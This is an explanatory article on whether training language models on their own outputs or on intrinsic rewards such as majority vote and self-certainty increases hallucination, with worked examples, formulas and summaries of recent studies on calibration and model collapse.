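# Does unsupervised or intrinsic-reward training amplify hallucination in language models?

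## What do hallucination, self-training and intrinsic reward mean, and what would count as amplification?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a question, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and work through problems (post-training).

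Much of post-training has relied on people to write example answers, compare the model's responses, or supply correct answers for a program to check against. This work is slow and expensive, and nobody knows the answers to some hard questions. Researchers have therefore tried training models on text the models wrote themselves, or rewarding them for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly. Neither method checks whether the answers are true. Language models already produce false statements that read like true ones, and this training could make those statements more frequent, make the model more confident in them, or do neither.

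### Hallucination, and where it starts

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A broader definition, suited to models that summarise documents or search the web, also includes statements that the model's sources do not support. Researchers have not settled on either definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. The distinction matters because readers can tell from "Perhaps 1934, but I am not sure" that the date may be wrong, but cannot tell this from "1934"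 alone.

Models hallucinate before any self-training begins. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation does not depend on errors in the training text. It compares two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting, if one accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold. Test that sorter on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, and its mistakes put a floor under the model's own errors:

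error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

For birthdays, the middle correction is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. So if the sorter misclassifies 10% of the mix, the model's error rate must be nearly 20%.

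A classifier can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete lower bound for such facts. The hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on an estimator by Alan Turing that uses the number of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

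Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed table of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but the usual scoring favors guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked responses simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstention (declining to answer).

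The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering is then worth, on average,

p − L × (1 − p).

If a correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p when wrong answers carry no penalty. Any guess then beats abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, the expected score is 2p − 1, so guessing beats abstaining only when p is above 50%. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.4, and one with an 80% chance has +0.6. For a penalty of L points, the break-even probability is L/(1 + L), which is 75% when the penalty is 3.

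Whether a change improves a model's score can depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain whenever its two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but wrong answers also fell, from about 28% of questions to about 9%. When one point is subtracted for each wrong answer, the average score therefore rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

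### Self-training

Self-training means training a model on text it generated itself, with or without a filter or a reward. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran about the simplest version possible in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each. They then fine-tuned it on all the answers, right or wrong, and asked the resulting model the same questions. They did this for five rounds. The standard loop used no answer key.

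In other versions, a developer may keep only the answers the model is most confident in, or mix in reference answers that people wrote. Instead of keeping or discarding each response, reinforcement learning gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and uses that score to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

### Policy, rollouts and one GRPO update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it can be treated as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy, including its reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes a widely used training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One update works as follows.

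1. The training program samples a group of G rollouts for one question from the current policy.
2. It gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. It turns rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its group: Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (their standard deviation).
4. It changes the policy's parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update.
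5. It subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each sampled token the penalty is proportional to ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The expression is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model is asked what year a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1934. Of eight rollouts, five answer 1932, two answer 1934 and one answers 1931. With an outcome reward, which checks answers against the known truth, the two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The advantages are then about +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. If a majority vote replaces the answer key, each 1932 rollout gets an advantage of about +0.77, and the other three, including the two correct ones,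 get about −1.29. The update is otherwise identical, but it makes the wrong year more probable.

If all eight rollouts agree, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the policy, whether the answer is right or wrong. The KL penalty does not push the policy toward the correct answer either. It limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, and 1932 was already the reference model's most likely answer.

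### Four intrinsic rewards

An intrinsic reward is one that the training program computes only from the model's own probabilities, answers, judgements or internal activations. In older reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues point out, the term usually means a reward for novelty, which works almost in the opposite direction. "Unsupervised" is broader than "intrinsic". *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) separates intrinsic rewards from external ones that also need no human labels, such as those that check outputs against the text of an unlabelled corpus.

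In the formulas below, a response y has T tokens, y₁ to y_T, and πₜ(v) is the policy's probability for token v at position t, given the question and all earlier tokens.

Majority vote pays for agreement with the group:

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most frequent answer among the G rollouts, and 0 otherwise.

Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. With U as the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability,

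r(y) = (1/T) × Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ),

where the KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)) is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they part.

Token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, and the reward is its negative:

r(y) = −(1/T) × Σₜ Hₜ, with Hₜ = −Σᵥ πₜ(v) log πₜ(v).

Sequence probability is the probability of the response as a whole:

r(y) = π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × π_T(y_T).

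The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a response gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred, so the raw product favours short responses. Some methods use the average log-probability per token instead.

Self-certainty and token entropy are nearly interchangeable for small changes, but self-certainty can keep rising after entropy has almost reached zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 1.39. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08 and 0.17. If the three small probabilities then fall to 0.0001 each, self-certainty rises to about 5.5, while entropy can fall by no more than the remaining 0.17. Because self-certainty has no upper limit, a policy rewarded for it can keep increasing its reward even when it is already almost completely certain.

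According to He and colleagues, self-certainty, entropy and sequence probability work as rewards only if higher confidence goes with correctness, and majority vote works only if agreement across samples goes with correctness. Yang and colleagues add that sequence probability and entropy are not probabilities of being correct. In the sentence "She was born on 7 March", for example, most tokens are routine wording and only one or two carry the fact, so an average over all tokens gives the fact little weight. Majority vote avoids that problem by looking only at the final answer, but it works only if a program can extract and compare the answers and if wrong answers vary across samples. It fails when the model repeats the same wrong answer in most samples, as with 1932 above. He and colleagues also prove, under assumptions that need their own discussion, that intrinsic rewards push a policy towards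 the answers it was already most likely to give, which is called sharpening.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives a probability above a stated threshold. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.95 and measures confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The logarithm of that mean is the average log-probability per token, which some training methods use as an intrinsic reward. Training on such a reward directly favors higher values of the measure used to identify confident errors. Unless the training corrects the wrong answers or replaces them with abstentions, more of them will tend to cross the threshold.

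Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

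Suppose 50 answers have confidence 0.9 and 35 are right, while another 50 have confidence 0.6 and 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second. The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the plain average of the two gaps, 0.1.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.4, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. If the four confidences rise to 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.85, AUROC is still 0.75, although average confidence has gone from 0.70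 to 0.94 while accuracy has stayed at one half. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, report that confidence measures with good overall calibration are often poor at separating right from wrong answers to a single question.

Sumit and colleagues measured the two properties separately in their self-training loop, using 600 multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 57.3% correctly with an average confidence of 96.3% (an ECE of 0.391), so they first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy and measured drift from there. Overall accuracy barely changed after five rounds, ending at 56.7%, and AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, which is within noise. But average confidence drifted to about 5 percentage points above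 accuracy, and accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

### Five results that would count as amplification

The simplest is more wrong answers: the same questions, before and after training, and a higher error rate.

A model can also make more confident errors while it makes fewer errors overall. Here is an invented test of 100 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
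|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.95 or more | 30 | 54 |
| Right, confidence below 0.95 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.95 or more | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong, confidence below 0.95 | 36 | 18 |

After training, accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, and confident errors rise from 4 to 18. Someone who acts only on answers with confidence of at least 0.95 is misled about 12% of the time before training (4 of 34 answers) and 25% of the time after (18 of 72).

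Huang and colleagues made this fourfold count for real models on 22,267 factual questions. The instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave about a fifth more wrong answers than the base version, 12,090 compared with 9,947. Wrong answers at 0.95 or more rose from 38 to 596. The post-training they compared was mostly not self-training, so the figures show that the two counts can rise by very different proportions, but not how self-training affects either one.

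Amplification may also mean that a model becomes more fixed on one particular falsehood. A model that answered 1932 in five samples out of eight might, after training on its own answers, give 1932 every time and under every phrasing. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) names this possibility in its title. An overall error rate can miss this change because the question was already counted as wrong. Repeated sampling can reveal it. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a model had confidently answered wrong, instruction-tuned models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. Kim and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the question is rephrased about ten times to see whether any version brings out the correct answer. If some versions did before training and none do afterwards, the error has become harder to remove.

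A measure of amplification also has to account for abstention. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it scores −51 per hundred questions, compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Training that made a model like gpt-5-thinking-mini behave like o4-mini would nearly triple its false answers while slightly improving its accuracy. Majority vote has no built-in protection against this, because an honest "I don't know" earns zero reward when most rollouts for a question give a definite answer and one of those answers is the most common.

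A long answer can contain several false claims, so amplification can mean a rise in their number or in their share of all claims. Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that one can call a biography wrong if it contains a single falsehood, but that it would be natural to recognise degrees of error. Suppose a model writes 20 claims before training, 2 of them false. If it writes 40 claims after training with 4 false, the number of false claims has doubled while their share is still 10%. If it writes 10 claims with 2 false, the share has doubled to 20% although the number is the same. A study that reports only one of these figures can miss amplification in the other.

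## Does training a model on its own text, with no reward, make it wrong more often?

If a developer trains a model on all of its own answers to a set of questions, right or wrong, the training has no effect on average under ideal conditions. The mistakes don't compound in this case because the model is trained on its true answers as well as its false ones.

### The zero-gradient argument

Fine-tuning moves a model's parameters in the direction that makes the training text more probable. For a response y, that direction is the gradient ∇ log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to y. If the training responses are exact samples from the model itself, the average gradient is

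Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

= ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Sumit and colleagues conclude that self-training does not have to sharpen a model. By the same reasoning, it does not have to make the model less accurate. If a model dates a bridge to 1932 in 60% of its samples, about 60% of the answers in the training data it writes will be 1932, which matches what it already predicts.

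The argument covers only the average update at the current parameters. An actual run uses a finite number of samples, so chance alone can change the error rate substantially. Suppose the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.6 and the correct year, 1934, a probability of 0.4. In each round it draws n answers, and training sets its probabilities equal to the frequencies in that draw. The expected frequency of 1932 stays at 0.6, so the expected error rate never changes. In any single run, however, the frequency drifts randomly, and a year that isn't drawn in one round can never be drawn again. Eventually only one year is left, and there is a 60% chance that it is 1932.

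Across many such questions, a model that was wrong in 60% of its samples on each question becomes wrong every time on 60% of the questions. It makes as many errors as before, but they are now systematic, because the model repeats the same wrong answer in most samples.

How fast this happens depends on n, the number of answers sampled per question. The probability that two answers drawn from the model differ shrinks, on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round. With 100 answers per question, it takes about 69 rounds to halve, while with a single answer it reaches zero in the first round. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when each round has many samples. These rates are not forecasts for a language model, because a real fine-tune moves only part of the way towards the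 sampled frequencies, and training on one question also changes the answers to others.

### Truncation and repetition

The standard loop that Sumit and colleagues ran on Qwen3-1.7B broke the ideal conditions in two common ways. One was sampling with a top-p setting of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. When a single token had a probability of at least 0.95, the sampler always chose it. This happened at 73% of steps in the starting model and at 90% after five rounds. The cutoff made the generated text more predictable than text sampled from the model's full distribution. Training on that text made the model put more probability on its most likely tokens, so the sampler then cut off more of the alternatives.

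The loop also trained on each answer twice, with one sampled answer for each of the 3,000 questions. The first pass moves the model towards that answer. By the second pass, the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model, and training on it again pulls the model further in the same direction.

Over four rounds, the model's average entropy per token on its own answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Sumit and colleagues then removed the two departures, separately and together. In the table below, "entropy kept" is the average share of entropy that remains from one round to the next. The last column again starts from the rescaled model, which was right 57.3% of the time.

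| Version of the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Accuracy after round 5 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 3 | 80% | 56.7% | +4.9 points |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 3 | 88% | 56.4% | −0.3 points |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 1 | 86% | 57.2% | +2.6 points |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 94% | 56.9% | −1.7 points |
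| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 100% | 58.2% | −7.3 points |

Repetition accounts for most of the sharpening. The run on a random half of the answers took as many training steps as the single-pass run and still sharpened more, so less training cannot fully explain why the single-pass run sharpened less. With one pass over exact samples, entropy barely changed (0.292 nats at the start, 0.296 four rounds later), which fits the zero-gradient argument. That result comes from a single run, and the model still became underconfident on the test questions even though entropy on its generated answers stayed flat.

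Accuracy hardly changed in any of these versions, but the standard loop caused more errors among the answers a user would trust most. On the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, errors rose from 16 to 24 out of 120. With single-pass training, they rose to only about 19.

The experiment's 600 test questions do not overlap with its 3,000 training questions, so it measures how self-training on one set of questions affects answers to another. It cannot show whether a model memorises its own false answers. If the model invented a birth year in round 1 and then trained on it, only a test on the training questions could show whether it had learned that year. The test was also multiple choice with no option to abstain, so it could not detect whether the model had stopped saying "I don't know".

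### Correcting the confidence without an answer key

Most of the change in confidence was uniform enough that a single number, the temperature, could undo it. Dividing a model's raw scores by a temperature above 1 before turning them into probabilities makes the probabilities more even. For two options at 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 gives about 0.81 and 0.19.

After each round, Sumit and colleagues adjusted the temperature until the model's average entropy over the test questions equalled that of the calibrated starting model, a method called entropy matching. This step needs no answers to the questions, although calibrating the starting model did require an answer key once.

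For the standard loop, expected calibration error was 0.090 with entropy matching and 0.089 with a temperature refitted on correct answers. This is a weak test, because keeping the original temperature also gave 0.090. Runs that had drifted further are more informative. When Qwen3-8B was trained on reference answers alone, the error was 0.247 at the original temperature, 0.057 with entropy matching, and 0.059 with refitting on correct answers.

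Rescaling doesn't change the order of the options, so the model still picks the same answer to every question and makes just as many errors. Its confidence does become a more accurate guide to how often it is wrong. But rescaling usually can't repair how questions rank against each other by confidence, and the standard loop had made that ranking less reliable among the model's most confident answers.

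### Model collapse

Earlier experiments ran for more rounds or under harsher conditions, and had much worse results. Researchers call the result model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on generated data loses diversity first and quality later. The best-known work is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024.

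Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the central mathematical result on model collapse. If you repeatedly fit a bell curve to n data points and replace them with n new points drawn from that curve, the curve's variance eventually shrinks to zero. The average squared distance between the curve and the original one grows without limit, because the centre wanders as the curve narrows. The centre moves by chance, with no tendency to go towards the truth or away from it. Chance fixed the bridge on one year in the same way.

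Language models do not always get less accurate as their output loses diversity. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small model from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions that all evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)", so a program could check every output. They then trained each new model, also from scratch, on output from earlier ones for 50 generations. Correctness dropped by about 20% in the first generation and then rose. When each model trained only on its predecessor's output, every generated expression was correct by generation 6, and the output had no diversity left by generation 39.

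The sampling method probably explains much of this. Briesch and colleagues sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 and rescales. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, six rounds of sampling this way and refitting perfectly raise the first to 99.5%. This makes the model more accurate when the favoured token is part of a valid expression, but it makes an error nearly certain when that token is part of a false date.

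Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, updated OpenAI's GPT-2 after every sequence it generated. They too sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and restricted each choice to the 500 most likely tokens. In the example they print, the model was only repeating itself by step 133. Higher learning rates and larger models made the collapse happen sooner. They measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, which reveals little about hallucination, since a model that can only repeat a phrase no longer makes plausible false statements.

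Some fast collapses may be software artefacts. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To sample a token, vLLM draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. If a user sets one random seed (the number that determines the sequence of draws) for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same draws. If a token's draw at step 5 is very small, vLLM picks that token at step 5 in many unrelated texts. Training then raises the token's probability, and if the next generation reuses the seed, vLLM picks the same token by a larger margin.

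Liu and Han trained the small model StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three generations. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when they reused one seed, but stayed at 0.999 when each text had a separate seed. Seven models from five families showed the same difference. The damage persisted after they gave the collapsed model separate seeds again, with one phrase still appearing in 46% of its texts.

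Models trained with separate seeds still degraded. Of eight, five drifted slowly and three turned incoherent within three generations. These runs also used top-p sampling at 0.95 and penalties on repeated words, so they do not contradict the zero-gradient argument. Liu and Han found the same shared-seed pattern in one published collapse pipeline, where about three quarters of the released texts from one round were duplicates, each appearing 54 to 60 times. They did not establish how much this affected that work's conclusions, and they checked no other published experiments, so the speed of the older collapses is somewhat uncertain.

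### Keeping the real data

In the bell-curve result, each round discards the earlier data. Matters change if the developer keeps the original data and adds every later generation to it. Qiao and colleagues give the formula, which they credit to Kazdan and colleagues: the expected variance settles at a fraction

α = sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

of its starting value, where n is the number of points added per round. For n = 10 that is 84%, and for n = 100 it is 98%. The expected distance from the original curve also stops growing. Each new round is a smaller share of the growing pool, so its sampling error moves the fit less and less.

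*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which accumulation also prevented collapse in language models and image generators. In one of Briesch and colleagues' set-ups, however, diversity still declined slowly, even though the data grew every round and 10% of each addition was fresh, correct expressions rather than generated ones. The two results need not conflict, because the formula assumes samples drawn exactly from the model's distribution. At a temperature of 0.8, each generation of data is less varied than the model that produced it, and accumulation dilutes that bias without removing it.

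Real data also adds information about what is true, which generated data cannot do, but the benefit may be limited to the questions the real data covers. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with correct reference answers, accuracy on unrelated test questions was 56.9%, no better than with plain self-training. The reference answers did make the model more cautious, lowering its confidence to 19 points below its accuracy. On the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 80.0% in the standard loop.

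### Experiments that measured facts

Few studies of model collapse check whether the model's statements are true. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, describes the evidence on language models as fragmented, with no standard tools and with measures of collapse that vary between studies.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, did measure factual accuracy. They repeatedly fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on Wikipedia text. In each round, the previous generation's model had written 25%, 50% or 100% of that text. They then asked each generation 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography, history and world religions. Accuracy fell sooner when more of the text was model-written. With 25% or 50%, the models went through a stage in which their answers were still well-formed and often confident, but more of them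 were wrong. With 100%, they soon lost the ability to answer at all, and accuracy approached the level of random guessing.

One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the model first gave the right answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6 it had switched to "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, and it gave the same wrong answer in generations 10 and 12. On this one question, the model developed a systematic and confident error. On another, about Buddhist hand gestures, it switched between right and wrong answers, and its confidence in the wrong one never exceeded 0.74.

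It is hard to say how much of this decline came from the synthetic text, because all three mixtures contained some and no run used human text alone to show the effect of repeated fine-tuning by itself. The history example is also puzzling, because generation 0 is the unmodified model in every run, yet it is shown giving the right answer at 0.999 in two runs and the wrong answer at 0.907 in the third.

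A further experiment suggests that the subject of the training text matters a great deal. Keisha and colleagues restricted the text to passages about world religions and tested the model on that subject. The model lost 0.05 percentage points of accuracy per generation, compared with 0.84 when it trained on general text. Both runs trained the model on its own writing, so that alone cannot explain the larger loss. The model may have been forgetting subjects that its training text no longer covered.

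Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, included the missing comparison. They gave medical questions to two sizes of Qwen2.5, along with the research abstracts needed to answer them. In one series of models, each generation trained on answers written by the previous generation, while in a control series, each generation trained on the original human answers. They then used a program to find the diseases and chemicals named in each answer, and calculated the share that also appeared in the abstract.

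| Change over three further generations of the 3B model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Named diseases and chemicals found in the abstract | −24 points | +9 points |
| Average answer length | +18 words | −5 words |

In the smaller model too, support from the abstract fell by 16 points in the series trained on the model's own text and rose by 5 in the control series, though answers grew by about the same amount in both. If hallucination includes any statement the model's sources don't support, this is close to a direct measurement of increased hallucination. Repeated fine-tuning cannot explain the drop, because the control series went through the same number of rounds.

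The measure is crude, however. The program looked for matching text, so it counted synonyms as unsupported, and an unsupported term may still be medically correct. Bhandari and Lingthep say their results do not establish a rate of clinical hallucination. Their method was also very far from exact sampling. The model chose the most likely token at each step, subject to rules against repetition, and then trained on every answer three times. The experiment gives good reason to avoid that recipe when answers should stick to a source, but it is much weaker evidence that a single pass over exact samples would have the same effect.

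### Filtering by the model's own confidence

A developer with no answer key can still try to discard bad answers before training, using the model's own confidence to identify them. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds without enough real data, and that filtering by internal confidence can prevent collapse even when all the training data is synthetic. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method generates several candidate answers to each prompt and scores them with the fixed base model. The selection standard therefore stays the same while the trained model changes.

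Qiao and colleagues prove nearly the opposite about a different filter. Their example is a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients, who are only a narrow part of the population. The proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve, that the filter keeps the samples nearest to a fixed target, and that the model starts close enough to be drawn towards it. Under these assumptions, the centre of the curve moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. Accumulating the original data no longer prevents this.

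For example, suppose the target is already at the centre of the curve and the filter keeps the nearest half of the samples. That half has only 14% of the original variance. The curve's variance therefore falls to 14% after one round if each round replaces the data, or after ten rounds if the data accumulate. With accumulation, variance falls more slowly, roughly as a negative power of the number of rounds, but every batch added to the pool is still narrower than the model that generated it. Sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect.

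The two theorems are compatible because they concern different filters and different kinds of failure. Fu and colleagues bound the error of the trained model, while Qiao and colleagues define collapse as loss of variance. Losing variance is not itself a failure when a question has one right answer, since a model that gives that answer every time makes no mistakes. Hallucination depends on whether the training target is correct, and neither theorem guarantees that it is. A filter that relies on the base model's confidence has no basis for rejecting a false answer in which that model is already highly confident.

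Sumit and colleagues added a simple confidence filter to their own training loop. After each round they kept the half of the answers in which the model was most confident, and compared this with keeping a random half. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.2% with the confidence filter and 56.4% with the random one. But the confidence-filtered model ended with confidence 4.6 points above its accuracy, whereas the comparison models were almost exactly calibrated. It also sharpened faster, keeping 83% of its entropy per round rather than 88%. This was a single run. It does not test the theorem of Fu and colleagues, because it filtered across questions instead of choosing among several answers to each one.

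## What has been proved about training on a model's own confidence or agreement?

Several groups have proved that rewarding a model for agreement or confidence pushes it towards the answer it already gives most often, whether or not that answer is true. Their proofs rest on assumptions that real training only partly meets. These rewards change the model because they favour some answers over others, whereas training on all of the model's own answers, true and false, has zero effect on average.

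### One step of majority-vote training

He and colleagues start from the standard objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and a larger β holds the policy closer to it. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this equation to express r(y) in terms of π*(y), and substitute it into the objective. The objective becomes

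β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π = π*, so that is the maximum.

With a majority-vote reward, the factor exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for the winning answer and 1 for everything else. He and colleagues use the current policy as the reference at each step. Call an update a full step if it goes all the way to the best policy. If the winning answer has probability p beforehand, a full step raises it to

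p_new = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is easier to follow in terms of odds, the probability of an answer divided by the probability of all the others:

p_new/(1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Each full step multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). The probabilities of the losing answers all shrink by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change.

Suppose a model dates a bridge to 1932 with probability 0.40, to the correct year, 1934, with probability 0.35, and to other years with a total probability of 0.25. With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds that it answers 1932 by about 2.72.

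| Full steps | 1932 (false) | 1934 (true) | Other years (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Three steps of training raised the share of wrong samples from 65% to 96%. If the bridge had really opened in 1932, every number in the table would be the same, but training would have raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. The truth affects the outcome only through the model's starting probabilities, and this holds for every theorem about intrinsic rewards discussed below.

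### Theorem 1 and its proof

He and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes what happens over many rounds, each with N rollouts, a vote and one update. It has two assumptions:

- The same answer wins every vote.
- The probability of that answer rises at every step.

They conclude that this probability converges to 1, with its distance from 1 multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. Responses that give the winning answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. In the limit, the model always gives the same answer but can still reach it by different reasoning.

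The conclusion does not follow from these two assumptions. Suppose the probability of the answer 1932 goes from 0.40 to 0.45, then to 0.475 and 0.4875, with each rise half the size of the last. The probability rises at every step, and 1932 can win every vote, but the probability never passes 0.50.

The proof in the paper's appendix makes a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance a full step would cover, which is enough to give a limit of 1. One inequality in the proof points the wrong way because the proof applies a rate of shrinkage from the start that holds only near the end. This is easy to fix. The probability only rises, so a slower rate calculated from its starting value holds throughout.

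The stated rate of e^(−1/β) also holds only for full steps, and even then only the odds follow it exactly. In the bridge example e^(−1/β) is 0.37, but the first step multiplies the distance from 1 by 0.59 (from 0.60 to 0.36), and the next two multiply it by 0.47 and 0.41. If each update covered only a tenth of a full step, the distance would eventually shrink by about 6% per step instead of 63%. By default, He and colleagues trained with no KL penalty, so there is no β to put into the formula. For such runs the theorem gives at most the direction and the end point, and the speed depends on the learning rate.

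He and colleagues checked the two assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The "majority" answer can be far below half, and here it started with only 7% to 15% of the probability. On each problem, the same answer won every vote, and after 50 updates its probability was between 98.5% and 99.8%.

### Votes with few rollouts

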